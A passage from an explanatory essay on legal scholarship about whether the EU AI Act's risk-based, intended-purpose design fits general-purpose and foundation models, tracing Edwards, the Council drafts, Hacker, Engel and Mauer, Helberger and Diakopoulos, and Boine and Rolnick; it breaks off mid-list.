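# Legal scholars on whether the EU AI Act fits generative AI and foundation models

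## The draft Act before ChatGPT and Lilian Edwards's critique

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the proposal and adopted the Act in 2024. It governs the development, sale and use of AI systems in the EU and also binds companies based elsewhere that sell there.

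The Commission wrote its proposal for systems that do a particular job, such as scoring loan applicants or matching faces. This fits poorly with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Some legal scholars saw the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many more did afterwards. Lilian Edwards, a UK-based scholar of internet law, described it in March 2022. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wrote about it in 2023, as did Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, and Claire Boine and David Rolnick. They disagree mostly about how the law should divide duties among the companies in the value chain, which are those that train, adapt, sell and use a model.

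### A product-safety law for AI

Three months after the Commission published the proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of its wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products. That decision is part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common method for regulating lifts, toys, medical devices and protective equipment. Under this product-safety approach, the law sets essential requirements, and the manufacturer checks its own product against them before sale, a step called conformity assessment. A product that passes gets the CE mark and can circulate freely in the EU. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority does the assessment before it allows the drug onto the market. The 2008 decision leaves assessment to manufacturers on the ground that they have "detailed knowledge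 of the design and production process".

In the AI Act, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the vast majority of the proposal's obligations fell on the provider. Far fewer fell on the company or public body that used the system, called the "user" in the drafts and the "deployer" in the adopted Act.

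The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk, which determined how much a provider had to do. It banned a few practices, including some forms of manipulation and of social scoring by public authorities. Most of the rules applied to high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems only had to be disclosed as AI, and for everything else the Commission relied on voluntary codes of conduct. The *Explanatory Memorandum* defended this design as proportionate because the heavy burdens would apply only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

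A system could become high-risk by two routes. It could be a regulated product or a safety component of one, for instance in a lift or a medical device. Or it could appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice and democracy

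The Commission could later add uses within these areas, but not a ninth area.

A system's intended purpose determined whether it was on the list. The drafts defined this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The test therefore depended on how the provider described the system, regardless of what the system could do.

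Take a company that writes a program to rank job applicants by their CVs and sells it to employers. Classification ran in three steps:

1. Does the program fall under one of the bans? It does not.
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? Again no.
3. Does its intended purpose fall under Annex III? The sales brochure offers a tool for choosing among applicants, and employment is on the list, so the program is high-risk.

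The company then had to set up quality and risk management, ensure that its training data were relevant and representative, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the program suitably accurate and cybersecure. For most Annex III systems, it could certify all this itself. It then entered the program in a public database, added the CE mark and started selling. The employer mainly had to follow the instructions and monitor how the program performed.

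If the same company sells nearly the same ranking engine to online shops for sorting product reviews, the third step has a different result and almost all the duties no longer apply. This makes sense for a program with one purpose. But a large language model will rank CVs if someone types in the request. If its developer never mentioned recruitment in any document, there is nothing to classify at the third step.

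Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had noticed a version of this gap in the draft Act's bans in 2021. The ban on manipulative systems covered systems "intended" to distort behaviour, and they expected few vendors to admit to that. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation, much as some companies sell stalking software as a tool for watching over children. They saw a similar gap in the ban on social scoring, where the vendor would blame the authority that used the score, the authority would reply that the score was not decisive, and nobody would be clearly liable.

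They also make a smaller point about sensitive data such as ethnicity, which developers need if they want to test a system for discrimination. EU data protection law restricts the use of this data, and the proposal lifted that restriction only for providers of high-risk systems. The developer of a general model was outside that class, so it apparently could not use the exemption even when its customers were building recruitment tools on the model.

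These were side remarks in a commentary on the whole proposal, and the one about general-purpose systems concerned vendors who deliberately evade the law. Edwards went further, arguing that the gap exists even when every company in the chain acts honestly.

### "AI is not a dishwasher"

Edwards (2022) wrote *Expert opinion* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute that works on data and AI policy. She published it on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. She welcomed the draft Act as the first comprehensive attempt anywhere to regulate AI and accepted that it was too late to change its basic structure. She wrote partly to warn other countries against copying it without examining it first.

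Her main objection is to the reasoning behind the product-safety approach, which puts the duties on the maker at the start. That makes sense for a dishwasher or a toy, because the maker knows best how to make it safe. "But AI is not a dishwasher", she wrote, and what later companies do with a system may matter as much as how the first one built it. She argued that AI systems change after sale as they meet new data and surroundings, and that several organisations are usually involved, with small firms relying heavily on services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. She also pointed out that some systems have no fixed use, and that others are only functions inside a larger platform. Facebook, for example, runs many at once for moderation, recommendation, search and advertising, and some of them may belong to other companies.

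Edwards illustrated the legal problem with an imagined value chain. An academic researcher puts a new training algorithm online for free. A start-up uses it to offer machine learning as a free service. A commercial cloud company pays to build the resulting model into its software, and a government department buys that software to deliver a public service. Providers around the world supply datasets along the way, and not everyone can see how they assembled them. The system becomes high-risk only at the last step, when someone first uses it to make decisions about public services. By then many parties have contributed to it, some of which have no contract with one another. The companies at the start can truthfully say they intended no high-risk use, and it is unclear who should certify the system.

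General-purpose systems were the hardest case for Edwards. A developer can sell the same facial recognition system to control entry to a prison or to watch shoppers for targeted advertising, so she thought it impossible to evaluate the system's risk in the abstract. Her other example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Companies were already building GPT-3 and similar models into translation tools, automated assistants and text generators, often in settings that the developer did not supervise and had not imagined. She described such models as extremely useful but also known sources of errors and discrimination. Yet they "may largely fall out of the controls of the AI Act", because the Act regulated uses, which are decided by the companies downstream.

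Edwards's most important point is that a company that turns GPT-3 into a recruitment tool would have duties under the law that it could not carry out. It probably cannot see the training or testing data, so it cannot check whether they are representative. It may lack the engineers to test the model, and its licence may forbid any changes. It could try to obtain these rights by contract, but she thought a large supplier highly unlikely to grant them, especially through a chain of intermediaries. The supplier has the data, the model and the staff, but no duties, because it did not intend the model for any particular use. Some duties, such as human oversight, would raise the opposite problem. A provider can design a system so that people are able to oversee it, but only the organisation that uses the system can put competent people in place to do so.

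The proposal did allow the duties to move downstream, because anyone who made a "substantial modification" to a system became its provider. Edwards doubted that this would work, since a public body that buys software off the shelf would not think it had modified anything. The definition supports her doubt. It covered technical changes that affect compliance and changes to the intended purpose for which a system had been assessed, but a general-purpose system would not have been assessed for any high-risk purpose in the first place.

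Edwards proposed making providers and deployers of general-purpose AI jointly responsible for assessing whether it meets the Act's requirements, without anyone first having to prove a substantial modification. A deployer that puts such a system to a high-risk use should, in her view, have a right of access to the training or testing data. She took the idea of joint responsibility from data protection law, where European courts had begun to divide responsibility among several organisations according to what each one controls.

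Edwards's diagnosis is stronger than her remedy. If nobody can evaluate a general system's risk in the abstract, OpenAI could not have certified GPT-3 as safe for recruitment before any recruiter used it. Joint responsibility would then have to mean something less than certification, perhaps providing data and fixing faults on request. Edwards admitted that dividing the duties was difficult and called for a "more nuanced appraisal" of who should do what and when. She did not carry out that appraisal, so her opinion leaves open what duties a model's developer has before it has any customers.

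Edwards also had objections that apply to the whole Act. It gave people affected by an AI system, such as rejected applicants, no say when providers certified the system and no right to complain when it harmed them. Data protection law gives such people rights, and in her view their complaints drive much of its enforcement. She proposed a European AI ombudsman to collect complaints and pass them on.

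She also called the risk classes arbitrary. The Act listed high-risk uses without criteria that a court could review, so the lists were political compromises. For example, an early Council draft added insurance and left out systems that claim to recognise emotions, with little or no explanation. The Commission argued that a list gives companies certainty and stops them from understating their own risk. Edwards agreed that companies could game self-assessment against criteria, and suggested outside auditors, though this would add cost and delay. She also wanted the assessment of effects on fundamental rights to cover more than high-risk systems.

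### The Council changes its mind

While Edwards was writing, the member states were redrafting the proposal. The Council's presidency, which rotates between governments every six months, writes the compromise texts. Portugal held the first meetings on the proposal from April to June 2021. Slovenia then produced the first partial redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November.

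Slovenia added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, described these systems as able to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and as having no intended purpose in the Act's sense. Because the Act assigned risk classes, and therefore duties, according to intended purpose, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who put the system to a regulated use or built it into a regulated system, even without changing it, became the provider. If a recruitment firm had built a CV ranker on GPT-3, the firm would have had all the provider's duties and OpenAI would have had none.

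Edwards approved of part of Article 52a, because it covered the downstream company without any argument over whether that company had substantially modified the system. But the article did not address the company's lack of data and of power over the model, and it exempted the large suppliers, whose role in certification she considered vital. The recital said that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with those further down the chain, but Article 52a did not make this a duty.

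France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, reversed course. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), of 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, with the stated aim of sharing responsibility fairly along the value chain. The new articles applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. For these systems, the Act's references to intended purpose were to be read as "possible use", which removed the reliance on intended purpose that had left general models outside the rules.

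The provider of such a system had to meet many of the high-risk requirements itself: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft did not extend the logging and human oversight requirements to these providers, which fits Edwards's point that some duties make sense only downstream. The provider also had to carry out a conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale and keep its documentation for ten years. These duties applied even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model that the customer trained further. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

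Article 4b also partly addressed Edwards's complaint about access. It required providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on top of them, and to give those companies the "necessary information" to comply. This was weaker than the access to data she had asked for, because providers could still protect their trade secrets, and it gave downstream companies no power to have the model changed.

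The Czech presidency worked on the text through the second half of 2022. Its final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), was broader than the French draft but slower to take effect. It extended all the high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight, to general-purpose systems, but none would apply directly. The Commission would first have to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed secondary rules, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. These would adapt each requirement to general-purpose systems after a consultation and an impact assessment, and the member states would keep the final say.

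Under Article 4c of both versions, a provider escaped these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse on the market had to act against it. In the French draft this duty began only with "statistically significant trends" of misuse, while the Czech text dropped that threshold and required measures in proportion to the scale and seriousness of the problem. Because of the opt-out, whether the duties applied again depended on the provider's own documents, and it was among the provisions that Hacker, Engel and Mauer later criticised.

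On 18 November 2022 the member states' representatives agreed unanimously to send this text to their ministers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and on 6 December the ministers adopted the text unchanged as the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament.

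## Hacker, Engel and Mauer: regulate the uses, not the model

Seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the German legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Andreas Engel and their co-author Theresa List criticised the Council's new rules in *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog. Hacker and Engel then developed the argument with Marco Mauer in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), which they revised several times before it appeared that June in the proceedings of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability.

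Hacker, Engel and Mauer write about large generative models, which developers train to produce new text, images, video or audio. They argue that the Act's strictest duties should apply to concrete high-risk uses, and to the companies that choose those uses, instead of to the pre-trained model. Like Edwards, they start from the fact that many companies contribute to one system. But they wanted to free the large supplier from most of the work of assessing high-risk uses, while Edwards wanted to involve it in that assessment.

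### The case against the Council's text

The Council's text of December 2022 defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as image recognition, speech recognition or translation, and that others may therefore use in many contexts. Hacker and colleagues objected that this definition catches even simple image recognition. A program may only detect faces in photographs, but a shop, a school and a police force can each build it into their own system. Since one of those systems may be high-risk, the developer of the face detector would have had the same duties as OpenAI. In their view, "general" should refer to the range of things a system can do rather than the number of places where it can be installed.

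Other researchers made a similar distinction. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's website for AI policy, classed image classification and voice recognition as fixed-purpose tasks, although the Council's list of general functions included both. It proposed reserving the term "general purpose AI system" for systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. That definition covers GPT-3 but not the face detector.

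A better definition would still have left large language models with a duty that their developers could hardly fulfil. Article 9 of the draft required the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to take measures against them. For a CV ranker this is a limited job, because the provider knows who will use the program and on whom. For general-purpose systems, however, the Council had replaced the intended purpose with every possible use. The developer of a language model would therefore have had to:

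1. list the high-risk uses to which anyone might put the model
2. work out the risks of each use to every right it could affect
3. develop measures against all of these risks

The Verfassungsblog post gives the examples of an employer who might use a model to rank job candidates and invite the best hundred to the next round, and a hospital that might use the same model to draft letters to patients from their files. An error in the ranking may keep someone from getting a job, while an error in a letter may lead a patient to take the wrong dose, so the two uses need different tests and experts. The post calls assessing all such uses "a task that borders on the impossible". It adds that, perversely, the more a model can do, the less likely its developer is to comply.

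This objection is strongest against the French draft, which would have applied the duties directly. Under the Czech text, the Commission could have limited the risk assessment to the most likely uses when it adapted the requirements, but it would not have been required to.

Hacker and his co-authors also thought that no provider of a versatile model could use the Council's opt-out, because the provider had to exclude all high-risk uses in good faith. A provider whose model can summarise CVs, for example, knows that some customers will use it for that. On this reading, the opt-out would have worked at best for the face detector and failed for the models that the Council mainly had in mind. A court might have read the conditions more generously and required signs of actual misuse, but a company could not have relied on that.

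Their third objection is about competition. If every versatile model is high-risk and its developer must prepare for every use, only companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, with its partner OpenAI, can afford to release one. Smaller firms and developers who publish models for free would drop out. The Verfassungsblog post added that if developers kept their best models out of the EU, European companies would build on weaker and less well-tested ones, and their products might be less safe for customers.

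Hacker, Engel and Mauer give no estimate of the costs, so this remains a plausible prediction. The French draft exempted small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. That exemption would have protected the smallest start-ups, but not a growing European developer that passed the limit while still far smaller than Google.

### The Parliament's plan to list generative AI as high-risk

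The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. In February 2023 the two members leading its work on the Act proposed adding generative AI to the high-risk list in Annex III, including systems whose output could be mistaken for human writing. A chatbot's developer would then have had all the high-risk duties, however its customers used the product.

Hacker and colleagues also opposed this. In one of their examples, a chatbot writes a birthday invitation that nobody would recognise as machine-made. Under the plan, being able to do this would have put the chatbot in the same class as software that decides on loans or asylum claims. Their other example, a hate campaign, is dangerous, but the harm has little to do with whether the text passes for human writing, since abuse hurts its targets even when they know that a program wrote it.

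The high-risk duties would also have been a poor remedy for a hate campaign. They consist mostly of checks and paperwork before sale, and they include no way to report a hateful text or to have the developer stop its model from producing more. The plan would have kept the main faults of the Council's text. Developers would still have had to manage risks across an open-ended range of uses, and the expense would again have favoured the largest developers.

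### Who should do what

To assign duties more precisely, Hacker and colleagues distinguish four roles:

- A developer pre-trains the model.
- A deployer fine-tunes it for a particular use, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. (The adopted Act uses the same word for a professional user.)
- A user generates output with the finished product, either at work or privately.
- A recipient is exposed to the output, like a consumer who sees an AI-written advertisement.

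Suppose a start-up fine-tunes OpenAI's model to score CVs and sells the program to a bank. OpenAI is the developer, the start-up is the deployer, the bank is a professional user, and an applicant who gets a letter written by the program is a recipient. Under Hacker, Engel and Mauer's proposal, the start-up and the bank would have the high-risk duties, but only for scoring CVs. OpenAI would not have to consider recruitment or any other high-risk use.

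The Verfassungsblog post defends this with a comparison from product safety law. A manufacturer of ordinary screws does not have to make them strong enough for combat aircraft, because then nobody could afford screws for furniture. The strict standards apply only when someone uses screws to build an aircraft. The comparison works for costs but less well for what the user can know about the product. An aircraft maker can measure a screw and test it until it breaks, whereas a start-up that rents access to a language model cannot inspect its training data and may not know why the model ranks one candidate above another.

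In a summary posted on the Oxford law faculty's blog in March 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer wrote that developers, deployers and users would have to work together to comply even with these narrower rules, so they wanted to make cooperation compulsory. Developers would have to give deployers the information they need, with protection for trade secrets modelled on pre-trial discovery in the United States. In discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents before the trial, and a judge can set strict conditions on the other side's access to trade secrets.

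Joint liability, modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would give the companies a further reason to cooperate. Under that regulation, when several organisations share responsibility for unlawful data processing that harms someone, that person can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. An applicant whom the CV program had treated unlawfully would not need to find out whether OpenAI, the start-up or the bank was at fault.

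Hacker, Engel and Mauer made an exception for discrimination to their principle of regulating uses rather than the model. They proposed that developers should follow a version of the Act's rules on data quality. Developers collect much of their training data from the internet, including the prejudices found there. If they correct a bias in that data, every product built on the model benefits. Otherwise, each deployer would have to look for the same bias separately.

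Developers and deployers would also have to publish how well their models perform and what problems with harmful content came up during development. The Verfassungsblog post also called for developers to report greenhouse gas emissions, and suggested that they release powerful models in stages to allow time for thorough checks. People who publish AI-generated content would have to disclose it. The post conceded that nobody could enforce this duty in every case, and suggested that developers build watermarks into the output, which would at least stop average users from hiding its origin.

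### Extending the Digital Services Act

For hate speech and disinformation, Hacker, Engel and Mauer turned to another law, the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022 to regulate online platforms such as Facebook. Under its notice-and-action rules, anyone can report content as illegal, and the platform must review the report and remove the content if it agrees. Platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations with recognised expertise in finding illegal content.

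The law's definitions leave out generative models. It covers companies that provide internet access, store data temporarily or host content, and hosting means storing information that a user has provided. The Verfassungsblog post argues that a chatbot's answer does not meet this definition, because the user provides only the prompt and the model produces the text. The law applies once someone posts the text on a social network, but by then it may already be spreading. The law generally does not cover closed groups on messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

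Hacker and colleagues cited experiments showing that such abuse was already possible. Despite ChatGPT's safeguards, people had got it to write large-scale hate campaigns and the code to distribute them as widely as possible. Hacker and colleagues proposed extending the Digital Services Act's rules on notice and action, trusted flaggers and independent audits to generative models, so that moderation would begin when a model produces a text rather than after publication. Helberger and Diakopoulos were more interested in the Act's requirement that the largest platforms monitor the risks they pose to society.

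The transfer is difficult because a chatbot's answer usually appears to only one person, whereas a Facebook post stays up where strangers can see and report it. A user who is preparing a hate campaign will not report the chatbot's answers. Trusted flaggers would therefore have to test the models themselves, somewhat as security researchers look for flaws in software.

Removal is also different, because deleting one harmful answer does not prevent the next one. The developer has to change the model's behaviour, or filter prompts and outputs, without blocking legitimate requests on the same subject. The proposal would still have given outsiders a way to report a harmful output and get a response, which the draft AI Act did not.

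### Minimum standards for every large model

On 11 May 2023 two committees of the Parliament agreed on a new text that replaced the February plan with separate duties for providers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) described these duties as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The committees defined a foundation model as one with broad training data and general output that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Providers would have to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not remove.

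Hacker, Engel and Mauer completed their final version the next day. The April version of the working paper had presented the remedy as four strategies: transparency, risk management, non-discrimination and content moderation. The final version arranges the duties in three layers: minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for high-risk uses, and duties to cooperate among companies along the value chain.

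The new first layer does not change the thesis much. The January post already proposed transparency duties for developers whether or not their model counted as high-risk, and the March summary included duties on discrimination and content moderation. The final version brings these duties together and states explicitly that some rules should apply to the model itself. So "regulate the uses, not the model" accurately summarizes only Hacker, Engel and Mauer's view of high-risk duties.

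Hacker and colleagues also continued to oppose a general risk-management duty for developers. They preferred the Parliament's definition of a foundation model to the Council's definition of a general-purpose system because it is based on what a model can do. But they argued that the Parliament's duty to assess and reduce all foreseeable risks in effect treated every foundation model as high-risk, the same complaint they had made about the Council's text. In their view, a developer can clean its data, publish test results and respond to reports without knowing who will use the model, but it cannot assess the risks of a particular recruitment process.

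### Whether downstream companies could comply

Hacker, Engel and Mauer admit that deployers and users, which are often much smaller than the developer, may be unable to meet the high-risk duties alone, which was Edwards's main point about GPT-3. Their remedy therefore depends on compulsory cooperation and joint liability, and both have weaknesses.

Discovery takes place between two parties to a lawsuit, under a judge, and it is often slow and expensive. A start-up needs information before it sells its program, and a large developer may have thousands of such customers. In April 2023 the Parliament's negotiators considered a simpler rule in a *Compromise Proposal on GPAI*. When a new company took over the provider's role for a system, the former provider would have to give it the technical documentation, information about the system's capabilities, and technical access or other help it needed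 to comply with the Act. This would be quicker than litigation, but the former provider could still protect its trade secrets. Unless someone independent decides what counts as a secret, the former provider can refuse almost anything on that ground. Hacker, Engel and Mauer's idea of borrowing from discovery has an advantage here.

Information would not always be enough either. If the start-up learns that the model is unreliable on CVs from people who changed careers, it can fine-tune the model or add a filter, but cannot retrain the model. Developers' duties on discrimination would cover some of these faults, but not ordinary inaccuracy or poor security.

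Joint liability might induce the developer to repair the rest, but the developer might be able to escape that liability. Under data protection law, an organisation does not have to pay if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A developer with no high-risk duties could try the same defence by arguing that the start-up chose the use and was responsible for checking it. Joint liability therefore works only where the developer also has duties it can breach, so the minimum standards matter more to the scheme than their late arrival suggests.

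Hacker later put much more weight on minimum standards for all general-purpose models. On 10 December 2023, two days after the EU's negotiators reached a deal on the Act, Hacker (2023) called its standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He wanted every developer to secure its models against attack, have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and run a system for preventing illegal output.

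He mainly argued that without rules for the models, the burden shifts to downstream companies, which have to fix the same error a thousand times. In economic terms, the developer is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In January he and his co-authors had warned against "prohibitive and inefficient regulation" of a model "at its source", but he now recommended "tackling the problem at the source".

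The two positions are partly compatible, because the January warning concerned the duty to prepare for every high-risk use, and Hacker still wanted to exempt companies that only fine-tune a model from the rules for model developers. But his emphasis had clearly changed. He now cited an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that compliance would cost about 1% of the total cost of developing models such as ChatGPT. That estimate suggests that smaller developers could afford to comply with substantial rules for their models, though it does not refute the earlier competition argument, which was about much broader duties.

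His position shifted further on open models. In January he had worried that compliance would cost non-commercial developers too much, but in December he recommended a ban on publishing even fairly capable models for download, because users can easily remove the safeguards once they have a copy.

### Relying on liability instead

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), four scholars of law and economics, rejected the premise that all these proposals share, that the law should sort AI systems by risk before anything has gone wrong. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, they proposed replacing the Act's complex high-risk rules with liability for harmful results. Who is liable would depend on how a company deploys the system and where the problem comes from.

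If a car park installs a program that reads number plates, the developer must update it when a country changes its plate design, but the car park's operator is responsible for drivers who use fake plates. A chatbot keeps changing as new data and user feedback come in, so its developer and the company that offers it to the public would be jointly liable for manipulation, such as someone feeding it biased data. Both would have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer could not pass this duty on to its customers by contract.

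This would spare developers from predicting every use and prevent large suppliers from using their bargaining power to escape responsibility. Kretschmer and colleagues also note that the company in contact with the public often lacks the knowledge or the power to correct a model, and that nobody can retrain a model after each complaint. They expect joint liability to make the two companies work together to find faster fixes.

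But liability depends on someone noticing the harm and being able to prove it. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and has usually lost the chance at the job before anyone corrects the fault.

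## Helberger and Diakopoulos, and Boine and Rolnick: rules for the models themselves

Other scholars wanted a model's developer to have duties before anyone has chosen a use for the model or been harmed by it. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who works on communication and computing at Northwestern University, made this case less than three months after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), they argued that generative AI differs in two ways from the systems the Commission wrote its proposal for.

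Helberger and Diakopoulos point to two features of generative AI, its lack of a fixed context and the scale of its use. Developers do not build such a system for any particular setting, and the same chatbot can write a poem, grade an essay or judge a CV. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months, partly because people need only ordinary communication skills to use it. Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that, as a result, lawmakers cannot sort such systems into risk classes, nobody can predict the risks, and private contracts end up settling much of what counts as safe use.

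### Duties that start too late

The draft Act classified systems by risk according to the provider's intended purpose, but ChatGPT's customers decide what to use it for. The Council's text covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems, and Helberger and Diakopoulos disliked both possible readings of that phrase.

On the narrow reading, the duties would begin only when someone put the system to a high-risk use. By then the developer has already collected the data and trained the model, and any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully used text can pass into many products. A developer with no duties until that point has little reason to look for such faults. They write that, with the Council's opt-out as well, the remaining incentive is "potentially close to zero".

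On the broad reading, every generative system would be high-risk, because someone might use it to rank job applicants. Helberger and Diakopoulos saw a serious danger of over-regulation in this reading. They did not explain why, but Hacker, Engel and Mauer had already described the burden on developers in their criticism of the Council's text.

Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore proposed a separate "general-risk" category. The draft Act already treated chatbots and deep fakes as a separate class with disclosure duties. General-purpose systems would likewise get duties suited to them, regardless of what customers did with them. Helberger and Diakopoulos do not specify most of those duties, but they say the rules on data should go further.

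The draft's data rules mainly concerned whether data were complete, accurate and free of bias. Helberger and Diakopoulos added "extraction fairness", their term for the legal and moral concerns about exploiting training data on a large scale without the creators' knowledge or permission, and without crediting or paying them. A collection of novels could be accurate and well balanced and still raise these concerns if the developer never asked the novelists.

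### Monitoring risks that nobody predicted

The Parliament's plan of February 2023 treated text that passes for human writing as the main danger. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought it was too early to know what the main danger was. They listed other risks, namely factual mistakes, overreliance on ChatGPT for legal advice, threats to privacy and cybersecurity, and regulators overwhelmed by the number of cases. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, is hard to change, so they preferred regular monitoring to adding more entries.

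Helberger and Diakopoulos based their proposal on Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They suggested a comparable duty for providers of "very large generative AI models", who would have to look for risks and reduce them. The final AI Act included a similar idea in its rules for models with systemic risk.

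This would spare lawmakers from guessing the dangers in advance, but it suits some developers better than others. OpenAI can study how people use ChatGPT, but it sees much less of how they use a recruitment product that a customer has built on its model. A developer that publishes a model for download may see nothing of its use. The essay also does not say how to measure "very large". Counting users, as the Digital Services Act does, would fit the argument about scale, but nobody can reliably count the users of a downloaded model.

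Platforms have since shown how such monitoring works in practice. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024, which Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called an important step towards transparency. But according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), the European board that oversees the law limited its own first overview to risks that had already materialised, although the law also covers foreseeable ones. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed monitoring largely to catch new risks early, so copying this practice would lose much of the benefit.

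### Safety by contract

When the law does not define a model's purpose, the contract between provider and customer does. In early 2023 OpenAI listed "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, therapy, coaching, finance and news, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. Some of these uses were not high-risk under the draft Act. The provider of the image generator Stable Diffusion went far beyond the Act's own bans, prohibiting defamation, harassment and medical advice, among other things.

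Helberger and Diakopoulos considered such rules useful, since customers often need the provider's cooperation to meet their own legal duties. But the provider knows more than the customer, usually has more bargaining power, and has a reason to push liability onto the customer. The draft set no requirements for the fairness or quality of the provider's instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted regulators to check both the instructions and the contract terms.

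Lilian Edwards and her colleagues later collected evidence on this point in a study of the terms and policies of 13 generative AI providers. According to *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the study found that providers assigned the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user. Edwards and her colleagues thought that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts, although the providers' own models write the text.

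Pandit and colleagues then examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's documents against 59 questions, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms helped them resolve their differences. None of the six providers clearly described its service's features or promised any level of quality, even to paying customers. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice. They also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, even though users cannot inspect or control the model. Users who break those rules risk losing their accounts.

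Edwards and her colleagues had asked whether competition might lead to fairer terms. It had not by late 2025, at least on these points. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where providers settle open legal questions on their own and users may unknowingly give up control over their creative work.

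The evidence is strong for consumers but indirect for the companies Edwards worried about in 2022, because researchers rarely see business contracts like the one a start-up signs when it builds a CV ranker. The Parliament tried to protect small firms. Article 28a of its 2023 text, which did not cover consumers, made unfair terms non-binding when another company had unilaterally imposed them on a small business or start-up that was supplying, or building on, parts of a high-risk system.

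### How intended purpose came to look workable

Claire Boine, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Ottawa, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, asked why the Commission had relied on intended purpose. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), a paper for the We Robot conference, they argued that the Act was based on an earlier view of AI as statistical software.

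In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy to reach goals. Its 2021 proposal defined AI as "software" that produces outputs for objectives set by humans. Boine and Rolnick attribute the change largely to two scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was mainly a regression with five or six variables, a formula fitted to past cases. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had correlated people's Facebook likes with their personality traits to target political messages. Neither the company behind COMPAS nor Cambridge Analytica called its product AI, but journalists and policymakers did.

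Intended purpose works well for a program like COMPAS. Boine and Rolnick compare such a program with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. One European standard applies to fabric meant for roads and another to fabric meant for dams, so the manufacturer can build and test it accordingly. A program that scores defendants also has one use, and its maker knows whom courts will use it on.

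Boine and Rolnick found three assumptions about harm in the Act that fit this older kind of software better than general-purpose AI:

- **Harm depends on a sensitive setting.** But ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement without anyone using it to make a decision about him.
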